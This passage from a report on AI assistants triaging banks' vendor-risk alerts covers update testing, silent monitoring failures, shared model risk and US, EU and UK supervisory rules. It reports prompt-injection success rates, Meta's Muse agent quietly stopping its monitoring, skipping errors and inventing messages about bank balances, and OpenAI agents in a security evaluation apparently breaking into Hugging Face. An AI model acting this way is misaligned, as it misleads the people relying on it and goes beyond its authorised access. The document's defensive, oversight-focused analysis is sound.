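A bank tests a specific model and prompt on alerts from a specific period, and all three can change. In November 2026, the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), which takes its title from the US government's new name for AI, gave bank examiners a framework for assessing the technology. The OCC recognises that a single validation may not be enough when model updates, prompts or third parties' modifications change how a system behaves, according to the law firm Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026). The National Law Review notes that vendors may modify the underlying models without any change to a bank's contracts.

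An update can improve a model in one respect and weaken it in another. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite completed 67.5% of ordinary tasks, and hostile instructions succeeded against it 17.6% of the time. A preview of its successor, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, completed 92.5% of ordinary tasks, but hostile instructions succeeded 41.9% of the time. The comparison is rough because the two models faced different numbers of attacks. A bank that tested only ordinary tasks would have seen the improvement but not the higher rate of successful attacks.

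Prompts carry a similar risk, because the same words can affect two models in opposite ways. When Nguyen and colleagues added their warnings about hostile text to the prompt, the share of tasks completed rose by 42.4 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and fell by 16.9 for Gemma 3 12B. A prompt that a bank has adjusted for one model may therefore do harm after the supplier replaces that model.

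The wording of a prompt can also have unintended effects. Meta's Muse agent sent some employees false messages about matters such as bank balances. A member of Meta's AI team attributed the messages to instructions that pushed the agent to write to users between sessions, according to Infobae's *Empleados de Meta alertaron que Muse, el agente de IA, accedió a mensajes y datos sensibles* (2026), which summarises a Reuters investigation. A bank that adds "avoid unnecessary escalations" to a prompt after reviewers complain about their workload could cause the opposite problem, where the AI fails to escalate alerts that need review.

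New kinds of incident can lower a classifier's recall even when the software stays the same. Osmonbekov (Fortune, August 2026) reported that Meta was the latest AI developer to disclose unexpected autonomous behaviour during security testing. Few banks' past alerts would involve a supplier's product behaving unexpectedly in a test, so a classifier trained on those alerts would have little basis for scoring such an incident.

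#### A fixed set of test alerts

The bank can guard directly against a change in the assistant by running every new version on the same set of alerts with known answers before it goes live. The set should include alerts that matched no vendor and alerts that an earlier version wrongly closed. The bank should store copies of the records the assistant would fetch, so that an update to the vendor register does not look like a change in the model.

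Suppose the set contains 100 material alerts. The old version escalates 95 of them. The new version escalates 89 of those 95 and misses the other six. If the two versions were equally good, all six disagreements would favor the same version only about 3% of the time, so the new version is probably worse. If the new version instead missed seven alerts that the old one caught but caught five that the old one missed, the difference could easily be chance.

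Language models can also give different answers to the same alert on different runs. Running the old version twice on the same alerts shows how many decisions change without an update. If four out of 100 change, five changes under a new version may also be random variation.

A fixed test set becomes less useful over time. Staff who see the results learn which alerts it contains and may adjust the prompt until those alerts pass, so part of the set should stay hidden from them. The set also cannot test how the assistant handles kinds of incident that emerged after the bank wrote it. The bank can add new cases each quarter, but it should report results for the original cases separately so that they stay comparable.

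Even prompt edits that look small need the same test as model updates. The bank should keep the old version available until the new one has passed, and sample more closures than usual for a few weeks afterwards. It also needs advance notice of changes, which depends on its contract with the supplier.

#### Tracking closure rates

Closure rates can reveal unannounced changes. The large bank in the earlier example closes about 785 of its 1,000 weekly alerts. If alerts were independent, that number would usually vary between about 760 and 810 by chance, so a jump to 830 would need explaining. Real alerts arrive in clusters, so the bank should base the range on its own history.

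But the closure rate can stay steady even when recall falls sharply. If recall fell from 95% to 50%, the assistant would close ten material alerts a week instead of one. Total weekly closures would rise from 785 to 794, well within the normal range, so the manager's chart would look unchanged.

Breaking the figures down by type of alert makes changes easier to detect. Suppose the bank normally receives 40 leak-site entries a week and the assistant closes ten. If it closes 25 in the week after an update, chance is a very poor explanation, although the overall closure rate has moved by only 1.5 points. Separate rates for each source, event type and group of vendors would help the bank detect many such changes, but they would also produce more false alarms, because the more rates the bank tracks, the more likely it is that at least one will look unusual in a given week.

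Comparing the two checks helps locate the cause. If closures jump but results on the fixed set stay the same, the incoming alerts or the bank's live records have probably changed. If results on the fixed set also change, the cause is probably the model or the prompt.

### Monitoring that stops without an error

If the monitoring service had failed at six o'clock on the Friday of the Pellbrook posting, the bank would have received none of that evening's 40 alerts. The vendor-risk team would have seen an empty queue, just as it would on a quiet evening.

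AI monitoring agents can fail while appearing to work. Reuters reported one case on 8 September 2026, the day Meta launched its Muse agent, in a story The Straits Times published as *Meta launches AI agent that can access other apps to send emails*. A Meta employee had asked Muse to watch for tickets and other items that sell out quickly. According to the employee's internal post, which Reuters saw, the agent stopped checking the page after about 15 minutes, passed over other errors without reporting them and sometimes turned monitoring off "for no apparent reason". Meta did not immediately respond to questions about specific incidents.

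This is one person's account of a consumer product, so it does not show how often a bank's monitoring agent would stop. But it shows why a bank should not rely on an agent to report its own failure. Someone waiting for tickets soon learns they have sold out, whereas a bank watching for a vendor's insolvency may have no reason to check on the agent for months.

An agent's messages do not prove that it is reading its sources either. Muse told one employee the balances of two bank accounts, although he had never connected an account to it, according to a later Reuters investigation that ran as The Straits Times' *Not a-Muse-d!*. Meta called the reported cases isolated incidents and said that the model had made up many of the messages that seemed to come from other people's accounts. The OCC's examiners have a similar concern that an AI system may keep running normally in technical terms while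 taking inappropriate or harmful actions, according to The National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”*.

#### Heartbeat checks

A heartbeat is a short signal that a system sends at regular intervals to show that it is working. A separate program raises an alarm if the signal does not arrive, because a system that has crashed cannot send a warning itself.

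A heartbeat that only confirms the computer is switched on would have missed the failure in the Muse case. A better one records when the system last read each source successfully and the date of the newest item it found. If the system reads a page every hour but the newest item is nine days old, it may be reading a saved copy.

The most complete check is to send a harmless test alert through the whole process. Each morning, one program puts a marked alert into the feed, and another checks that it reaches a reviewer's queue within an hour. This would detect a broken feed, a failed model or a full queue. Each source needs its own test alert, because an alert sent through the news feed doesn't test the sanctions feed.

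#### Expected-volume alarms

A bank can also raise an alarm when a source produces fewer alerts than usual. If alerts arrive independently at an average of *λ* a week, the chance of receiving none in *t* weeks is

*e*<sup>−*λt*</sup>.

The chance falls to 0.1% when *λt* is about 6.9, so the bank can treat silence as suspicious once it has lasted long enough that about seven alerts would normally have arrived.

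| Average alerts a week | Chance of an empty week | Silence before the chance falls to 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | Practically nil | About 29 hours |
| 7 | 0.09% | 7 days |
| 3 | 5% | 16 days |
| 1 | 37% | 48 days |

For a busy news feed, the alarm would go off in just over a day. For a source that produces one alert a week, it would take nearly seven weeks, which is far too long if the source covers insolvencies. Heartbeats are therefore most important for quiet sources. Weekends and clustered alerts also make long silences more common than the formula predicts, so a bank would have to set separate limits for both.

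The total number of alerts can hide a partial failure. If a service that normally sends 200 alerts a week loses its ten leak-site alerts, the total falls by only 5%. Counting alerts by type would help, as would comparing the service's daily count of alerts sent with the bank's count of alerts received.

The bank's internal counts should also add up. If 1,000 alerts arrive and the records show 215 escalated and 770 closed, 15 are unaccounted for. They may be unreadable notices dropped at intake, or alerts waiting in an unmonitored queue. The bank should find them before it calculates anything else, since they belong in neither the precision nor the false omission rate.

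Reviewers can help catch missed alerts if their screen shows when each source was last read. "No new alerts; all nine sources read since 8.00" is much more informative than an empty list, and "insolvency feed last read on Tuesday" gives them a reason to call someone.

### Misses that many banks share

Banks that use the same model or data feed can all miss the same event. Suppose 100 material events each affect ten banks, and every bank's assistant has a recall of 95%. If the assistants make their mistakes independently, about 40 of the events will be missed by at least one bank, but the chance that all ten miss a given event is about one in ten trillion. If the banks use identical assistants and inputs, all ten will miss the same five events and catch the other 95.

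Each bank misses five events on average in either case, so a bank cannot tell from its own recall figures which situation it is in. The difference matters because a bank that notices a problem can question the vendor, who may then warn its other customers, and this does not happen when all ten banks miss the alert.

Using different models does not help if they depend on the same information. Two assistants that receive breach reports from the same monitoring service will both miss a break-in that the service overlooks. Two triage products may also run on the same underlying model, and their customers may not know. The National Law Review suggests that vendor contracts address "downstream AI providers", the companies whose AI the vendor relies on.

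Shared models make manipulation more damaging too. A vendor that serves 50 banks may send them all the same letter, and if it misleads one bank's AI assistant, it may also mislead assistants at other banks that use the same model.

Still, the same model does not always make the same mistake. Nguyen and colleagues repeated attacks that had succeeded against a model in one agent program on the same model in two others, Claude Code and Codex CLI. Only 102 of 456 attempts, or 22.4%, succeeded again. Some of the drop may be ordinary variation between runs, since the researchers repeated only attacks that had worked once. The study also tested deliberate attacks on computer agents, not accidental misreadings of vendor news. Even so, the result suggests that the prompt, the records and the surrounding software affect how closely errors match between two banks using the same model.

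Banks could look for shared misses by comparing records after a public incident. If a software supplier announces a break-in, each bank can check when it received its first alert and what its assistant did with it. If the misses were concentrated among banks using the same model, that would suggest the model was the cause. If banks using different models all never received the alert, the feed would be the more likely cause.

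A single bank can protect itself by using a second source and a different model for the vendors that could harm it most. It has less reason to protect the system as a whole. If the most popular model has a recall of 95% and a less common one 90%, a bank that chooses the popular one misses fewer alerts itself. But when many banks use the same model, they can all miss the same alerts, and each bank bears only part of the harm its choice adds.

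Supervisors are better placed to see that risk because they can look across banks. *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026), by Mayer Brown, another law firm, explains that the OCC contemplates an inventory linking each use of AI to its owner, provider, monitoring and fail-over arrangements. A supervisor with inventories from many banks could count how many rely on the same provider. However, the framework does not require banks to keep these inventories, and an inventory that names only the direct supplier would not show that two products share a model.

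### Alerts about the assistant's own suppliers

The assistant's supplier is also a third party, as are the developer of the underlying model, the cloud company that runs it and the services that provide its data. A writer in Infosecurity Magazine argues that firms should treat AI agents as a separate type of vendor, because agents can act on a firm's systems as well as hold its data.

Alerts about the assistant's own suppliers should bypass the assistant. If an intruder has tampered with the model, the assistant's assessment of the alert is unreliable, and if the model supplier has an outage, the assistant may be unable to process the alert. Even when the system works normally, the bank would be relying on the assistant to filter alerts about problems with the assistant itself.

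The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how complicated such an alert can be. Hugging Face hosts AI models and data sets that other organisations download. OpenAI's August technical report describes an attack between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents, taking part in a security evaluation, had probably carried it out.

A bank whose assistant used an OpenAI model and a smaller model downloaded from Hugging Face would have learned on 16 July that Hugging Face had been broken into. Four days later, it would have learned that the likely attacker was a system run by OpenAI. The bank would then have needed to ask Hugging Face whether anyone had altered the files it downloaded, and OpenAI whether its agents could have reached customers' systems. If the assistant had merged the second notice into the Hugging Face case, the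 bank might not have reviewed OpenAI at all.

The bypass can be a mandatory rule in ordinary code. It checks each raw alert for the names, former names and web addresses of every company the assistant depends on, and sends any match directly to a person. The list will be short, but it has to include suppliers' suppliers, and someone has to update it when the bank changes a model or a feed. Alerts about these companies should also arrive by a route that does not depend on them, such as a direct email from the supplier to a shared mailbox that staff read every day.

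The person who receives the alert needs the authority to switch the assistant off, and the bank needs a plan for handling the alerts that then build up. Reviewing every alert would take 167 hours a week, the same as a full shadow run, compared with about 36 hours for the 215 alerts the assistant normally escalates. Few teams could find the extra hours at short notice. Fixed rules, tested in advance, could at least put vendors with customer data and counterparties with large exposures first, while the remaining alerts stay open and marked as unread.

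A supplier may also disclose a fault long after it began. If it reports on 20 July that its model had been unreliable since 1 July, the bank must recheck nearly three weeks of closures, or more than 2,000 alerts at 785 a week. The bank can find them only if it recorded which model version closed each alert.

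## What supervisors ask for and what evidence a firm can show

No financial supervisor appears to have set a minimum recall for alert triage. Supervisors expect a bank to monitor its third parties, act on problems and report serious incidents on time, and they leave it to the bank to show that its methods work. If an AI assistant does some of this work, the bank must be able to explain the assistant's decisions as well as those of its reviewers.

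### The duty to keep monitoring

Triage helps firms meet a duty that supervisors call "ongoing monitoring". The Basel Committee asks banks to keep assessing their service providers' performance and risk, to report to the board and senior management, and to respond to problems. Its examples include worsening finances, security breaches, data loss and service interruptions, which are also the subjects of most vendor alerts. The monitoring should cover nth parties that are essential to a critical service.

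The Committee also wants banks to keep their third-party registers up to date, though a current name alone would not have been enough to match the Pellbrook alert to Corvane.

The Basel Committee wrote these principles for large, internationally active banks. Its decisions have no legal force (Basel Committee, 2025, press release), so national authorities decide how to apply the principles.

In the United States, the 2023 interagency guidance from the OCC, FDIC and Federal Reserve treats monitoring as one of five stages in a third-party relationship, after planning, due diligence and contract negotiation and before termination (Federal Reserve, 2023). Banks may fit the effort to the risk, but a bank that uses a third party remains as responsible for safe and lawful operation as if it did the work itself. The bank is therefore responsible for how Corvane handles customer data and for how a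 software company's assistant closes the bank's alerts.

Neither text discusses software that closes alerts. The natural reading is that each closure is the bank's own monitoring decision, even when software makes it. If the software closed a notice of a vendor's insolvency before anyone read it, the bank would struggle to claim that it had monitored that vendor.

### Reporting deadlines

A wrongly closed alert can also use up the time a bank has to report an incident, because the main deadlines for a first report to a financial supervisor are short.

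| Jurisdiction | First report due | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Within 36 hours | The bank determines that an incident is serious enough to report |
| European Union | Within 4 hours, and within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident | The bank classifies the incident as major |
| United Kingdom | Immediately | The firm becomes aware of a serious problem or has information that reasonably suggests one |
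| Singapore | Within 1 hour | The bank discovers a technology incident with severe effects |
| Canada | Within 24 hours | A technology or cyber incident meets the supervisor's reporting criteria |

The US rule, which took effect in 2022, covers incidents that materially disrupt a bank's operations or are reasonably likely to. The theft at Corvane probably would not qualify, because the statements would still go out. Service providers must notify their bank customers only of incidents that disrupt a service for at least four hours, so Corvane might not have to notify the bank under the rule either. Separate US guidance from 2005 does cover stolen customer data. It says the bank should tell its supervisor as soon as possible, and tell customers if their data has been misused or misuse is reasonably possible.

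The EU deadlines come from the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, and its detailed rules. Whether an incident is major depends on factors such as the number of clients affected, the data lost and the services involved. If a bank classifies an incident as major more than 24 hours after becoming aware of it, the bank still has four hours from the classification to submit its first report. A second report is due within 72 hours of the first, and a final one within a month of the second.

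A closed alert affects these reporting deadlines differently. In the United States, the 36 hours do not begin before someone has assessed the incident, so the bank may meet the deadline and still lose most of a week in which it could have protected customers. The British wording is stricter, because a closed alert is information the firm already has. Under the EU rules, lawyers could argue over whether a bank is "aware" of something only its software has processed. If an EU bank had closed the Pellbrook alert on Friday and reported the theft after Corvane's letter on Thursday, its log would contain the earlier warning.

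Banks can reduce this risk by measuring the time from an alert's arrival to the first human reading. An alert that arrives at 6.40 on a Friday evening and is first read at nine on Monday morning has waited more than 62 hours. Alerts that could lead to an incident report must therefore be escalated to someone who works weekends.

### What the April 2026 model guidance covers

In April 2026, US supervisors replaced their 2011 guidance on the models that banks use to estimate risk. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. It leaves out generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Its definition also excludes fixed rules if no such theory underpins their design or use.

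One triage assistant can therefore have parts on both sides of the line. The following classification is an inference from the definition.

| Part of the assistant | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A rule that escalates any missed payment above $10,000 | No | It is a fixed rule with no theory behind it |
| A rule that escalates when a formula puts the chance of default above 2% | Probably | The formula rests on financial theory |
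| A classifier trained on past alerts | Yes | It uses statistics to produce an estimate |
| A language model that scores or summarises alerts | No | It is generative AI |
| An agent that searches for more evidence | No | It is agentic AI |

If a bank replaces its classifier with a language model, the guidance no longer covers the scoring step, even though a missed alert does just as much harm as before. The agencies still expect the bank's own risk management to determine suitable controls for anything the guidance leaves out.

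Validators should test the whole chain, not only the covered part, because testing the classifier alone reveals nothing about alerts that fail at the matching step. Under the guidance, banks should consider how models depend on one another and on shared data, which is another good reason to test the whole chain.

Several of its other ideas work well for a language model. One is "outcomes analysis", which compares a model's outputs with what actually happened. For closed alerts, the bank has no outcomes to compare unless it investigates a sample. Another is "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people with the expertise, independence and influence to get a model changed. For a product bought from a vendor, the agencies suggest learning about its design, development data and performance, even if the vendor keeps the code secret.

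The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) bulletin, it may also be relevant to smaller banks with significant exposure to model risk. A bank with a two-person vendor-risk team will usually be below that size, and supervisors may not expect it to consult any of their guidance on models.

### The OCC's November framework

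The OCC addressed part of this gap on 4 November 2026 with Bulletin 2026-54, its "Super Intelligence" framework for examiners, which focuses on the generative and agentic systems that the April guidance leaves out. The framework sets no new requirements, and according to Sheppard's *OCC Issues Examiner Framework For Banks’ Use Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Mayer Brown points out that the wording is largely permissive, describing what a bank "may" document or "could" consider.

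The central idea of the OCC's framework is that controls could become stricter as the consequences of failure grow. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents. The OCC discloses that it used AI to help prepare the framework and that a person reviewed and approved the content.

The framework groups 16 components under six pillars. The questions in the table are examples of what an examiner might ask about alert triage.

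| Pillar | Subject | Possible question about triage |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the system may do | May it close an alert about a vendor that holds customer data? |
| Risk | The consequences of a wrong output or action | What would a missed insolvency cost? |
| Control | Preventing unauthorised or unsafe actions | Can text in a vendor's letter cause a closure? |
| Oversight | Who monitors the system and answers for it | Who is accountable for alerts nobody read? |
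| Resilience | Detecting and recovering from failures | How would staff work if the system stopped today? |
| Assurance | Evidence that the controls work | When did someone last investigate a sample of closures? |

The OCC distinguishes a person who approves each action before it happens ("in the loop") from one who watches a running system and can intervene ("on the loop"). According to the National Law Review, a reviewer may need the expertise, information, capacity and authority to reject or halt an action, and a large volume of approvals can make the review less effective. An assistant that closes alerts at night while nobody watches has neither kind of oversight. Reviewing a sample the following week is useful, but by then the alerts have already been closed.

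The suggestions on testing include adversarial tests and using one language model to judge another's output. For monitoring, Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that measures may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause material harm. This distinction is useful for triage because a system that performs well on average can still miss serious risks.

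A bank generally remains accountable for an AI system it outsources, including AI from a company with which it has no contract. If a vendor-risk product runs on another company's model, the bank has to deal with that model's failures too. The framework also suggests more frequent or thorough audits for some systems that are consequential, highly autonomous or fast-changing.

Mayer Brown notes that activity outside the approved purpose may count as a control failure even if the result looks reasonable. An assistant approved only to rank alerts should therefore not close even a harmless one. Mayer Brown also notes that a system approved for internal research may need further review before it affects decisions, as when a bank moves from a shadow run to live closures.

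The framework applies to the banks the OCC supervises. State bank supervisors published a separate AI framework for their examiners in September 2026, according to Steptoe.

### Which risk tier a triage assistant might fall in

The framework has four illustrative tiers, based on seven factors that Steptoe lists: the consequences of a decision, whether it is reversible, its customer or financial impact, the system's autonomy, the sensitivity of its data, how well people can explain its outputs, and where the system comes from. According to Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026), Tier 1, the most critical, covers systems with significant autonomy and a possible customer or financial impact, while Tier 4 covers systems under human control that expose no customer or financial data.

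In the OCC's examples for the upper tiers, real-time credit decisions are in Tier 1, while AI-assisted underwriting and messages that an agent sends to customers are in Tier 2, according to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026). Alert triage is not among the examples the law firms report, so the placements below are inferences.

| Design | Likely tier | Main reason |
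|---|---|---|
| Ranks public news about vendors, and people read everything | 4 | It uses no sensitive data and takes no decision |
| Ranks alerts using contracts and exposures, and people read everything | 3 | It uses sensitive data, but an error causes only a delay |
| Ranks alerts, but staff never reach the bottom of the queue | 2 or 3 | A low rank has the same effect as closure |
| Closes alerts about minor vendors, and people check a sample | 2 | It acts alone, but someone may catch its errors |
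| Closes alerts about sanctions, critical vendors or large exposures with no routine check | 1 | It acts alone where a miss could be very costly |

Staff can reopen a closed alert at any time, but they will do so only if they have a reason to look, and reopening cannot undo a transfer of customer files made in the meantime. This weakens reopening as an argument for a lower tier, though a bank could also argue for one because triage is internal and moves no money.

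A ranking assistant that starts in Tier 3 may move to a higher-risk tier without any change to its software, for example when two reviewers leave and the team stops clearing its queue. The framework does not assign fixed controls to each tier, so the bank still has to decide which controls the higher risk requires.

### The EU, the UK, Singapore and Canada

CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) describes international approaches to model and AI risk as increasingly different. These differences matter to a bank that wants to use the same AI assistant in several countries.

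| Jurisdiction | Third-party rules in force | Treatment of AI |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | DORA, binding since January 2025, for technology services | The AI Act's high-risk list includes credit scoring of individuals but not vendor alerts |
| United Kingdom | Supervisory expectations on outsourcing and third parties, since March 2022 | Model-risk principles for some banks, since May 2024, with a broad definition of a model |
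| Singapore | A binding outsourcing notice for banks, since December 2024 | In November 2025, the central bank proposed guidelines that include generative AI and agents |
| Canada | Guideline B-10 on third parties, since May 2024 | Guideline E-23 on models, including AI, takes effect in May 2027 |

DORA requires banks to keep a register of their technology service contracts and to include certain terms in those contracts. A triage assistant that a bank rents as an online service would normally belong on that register. Corvane's printing service is a less clear case, because Corvane handles a lot of data but delivers paper.

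Vendor triage is probably not a high-risk use under the AI Act. Counterparty triage could be high-risk if the counterparty is an individual borrower and the assistant's score helps decide whether that person is creditworthy.

The UK principles apply to banks permitted to use their own models to calculate capital. Under these principles, a model can have qualitative inputs and outputs, and banks should consider similar controls for complex fixed rules that materially affect decisions. A language model that labels an alert "dismiss" could therefore count as a model in the UK, while the US guidance would exclude it. In Canada, the same system would come under E-23 from May 2027. An international bank would probably save effort by testing to the broadest definition everywhere.

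### Contract terms

A bank depends on its contracts for much of the information that supervisors may ask about. Its contracts with ordinary vendors determine how soon it hears about problems. For critical services, the Basel Committee wants contracts to require incident reporting and to list the minimum information a report must contain, but it doesn't specify how many hours a vendor has to report. Corvane, a printer that holds 240,000 customers' account details, is not critical to the bank's operations, so its contract might not include such a clause. However, the Committee also suggests extending the stricter treatment to non-critical arrangements that pose higher risks, and the arrangement with Corvane fits that description.

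If the contract had required Corvane to report any suspected theft within 24 hours, and Corvane had noticed the leak-site entry on Friday evening, the bank would have heard by Saturday evening. The clause should also require notice of a change of name or web address. Giving that notice would have taken Corvane almost no effort, and it would have allowed the assistant to match the alert.

The contract with the assistant's supplier needs different terms. The National Law Review reports that the OCC encourages banks to consider whether suppliers must give advance notice of material changes, and whether the bank has enough rights to monitor, test, restrict or terminate the use of their systems. Mayer Brown recommends writing testable limits into the contract. For example, a firm can test compliance with "the assistant may not close an alert that matches no vendor," but not with "the assistant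 will exercise appropriate caution."

Mayer Brown also suggests a compromise for higher-risk uses when the parties negotiate. The bank could agree to be entitled to a remedy only for material breaches of the limits, as long as the supplier still reports every action outside them. For triage, those reports may be more useful than compensation, because one alert closed outside the limits may reveal a fault that affects hundreds of others.

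The bank also needs contract terms that give it the full closure log in a form it can search without the supplier's help and let it keep that log after the contract ends. Otherwise, it could change suppliers and lose the only record of what the old assistant closed.

### Whether non-binding guidance is enough

People who study bank supervision disagree about how much this voluntary language achieves. *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an American Banker commentary on the April guidance, reports that the American Bankers Association welcomed the guidance for making room for responsible innovation. The commentary agrees that applying the 2011 guidance rigidly to language models had slowed careful projects, but objects that the agencies removed one framework without replacing it. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*,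 argues that banks are still obliged to deal with the risks even without guidance.

The OCC's November framework came after both articles and addresses part of the complaint for OCC-supervised banks, but it does not settle how much pressure an examiner can apply. Under an OCC rule reproduced by CustomsMobile, examiners will not formally criticize a bank for failing to follow guidance, though they may cite guidance as an example of sound conduct. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) says much the same about the model guidance, but specifies that non-compliance "alone" will not lead to criticism. The Federal Reserve adds that supervisors can still act on violations of law, and on unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk.

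That power may be getting harder to use. Mondaq's *2025 Wrap-Up Of Supervisory Changes At Federal Banking Agencies* describes an OCC and FDIC proposal to raise the threshold for formal examination findings, made after staff cuts had reduced the number of experienced examiners. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants regulators to scrap recent policies of this kind because they could obstruct oversight of AI-related risks.

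The U.S. Bank case supports the critics, because the bank did not have its monitoring software independently validated despite years of OCC recommendations. The large penalties came later, under binding money-laundering law. No comparable law covers most vendor alerts, so a bank that ignored advice about vendor triage might face little consequence until something went wrong.

Flexibility also has an advantage. A small bank would find it almost impossible to prove that it met a legal minimum of 95% recall, and a bank could meet the minimum on paper by investigating its sample of closed alerts carelessly. A more practical rule would require any firm that closes alerts automatically to investigate a random sample of them and keep the results, without setting a minimum recall. US guidance does not currently require this. In April, the agencies said they planned to ask for public comment on banks'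 use of generative and agentic AI, which would be a good time to consider such a rule.

### An evidence file

A bank can collect this evidence without waiting for a rule to require it. An evidence file for a triage assistant could contain nine items.

| Item | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Permitted uses | The alerts the assistant may rank or close, and those it must pass to a person |
| Versions | The model, prompt, rules and data sources in use on each date |
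| Closure log | A record of every alert that ended without human review |
| Recall estimates | The result, its range, the method and the version tested |
| Overrides | Every case in which a reviewer disagreed with the assistant, and what happened next |
| Change tests | Results on the fixed test set before each update |
| Named owner | The person who answers for the whole process, including unread alerts |
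| Shutdown plan | Who can switch the assistant off, and how staff would then work |
| Independent audit | Findings from someone who did not build, run or sell the assistant |

The closure log takes the most planning. For each alert, it should hold the original text, the arrival time, the searches and their results, the records the assistant used, the score, the reason for closure and the versions involved. The large bank in the earlier examples closes about 785 alerts a week, or nearly 41,000 a year, and the text of their records needs little storage.

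For the Pellbrook alert, the log would show that the assistant searched the vendor register for "Pellbrook Mailing", found no result, assigned no score and closed the alert at the matching step. An investigator could see within a minute that the assistant had never searched for the web address. A log that recorded only "closed, low risk" would omit the cause and be wrong, because the assistant never assessed the risk.

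A bank should report its recall estimate with a range. For example, it could write, "In a two-week shadow run, version 4 would have escalated 38 of 40 material alerts. Its true recall is probably between 83% and 99%. Reviewers may have missed some material alerts." An examiner would learn very little from "The assistant is 95% accurate." The bank should also note if it has since moved to version 5 and report results for unmatched alerts on a separate line.

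A reviewer who overrides the AI's proposal to close an alert may have caught a mistake or may be cautious by habit, so the file should record what a full investigation later found. It should also list alerts that the AI escalated and reviewers dismissed, but that later turned out to be material.

The owner should be senior enough to stop the assistant and fund the extra reviewing this requires. In a small bank, this may be the compliance officer. A supplier cannot fill the role, because accountability stays with the bank.

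A shutdown plan is convincing only if staff have tried it. Twice a year, the bank could switch the assistant off for a morning and record how long reviewers wait for the original alerts and how many alerts are still unread at noon. A plan that depends on the supplier's help desk would probably fail during an outage affecting all the supplier's customers.

Internal audit can begin by picking 30 closed alerts at random from the log and trying to reconstruct each decision from the records. If one entry in ten is incomplete, a sample of 30 will include at least one such entry about 96% of the time. If one in 100 is incomplete, the chance is only about 26%, so a clean result does not prove that the log is complete. The auditor should also take some raw alerts from the monitoring services' own records and check that each one appears in the bank's system. This can find alerts that disappeared before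 the assistant could log them.

A two-person team can keep most of the file in a spreadsheet and the log in the triage software. The recall estimate will be the weakest part, because a small bank sees few material alerts. If the auditor concludes that the evidence does not justify closing alerts automatically, the bank can still use the assistant to rank alerts and have staff read all of them.
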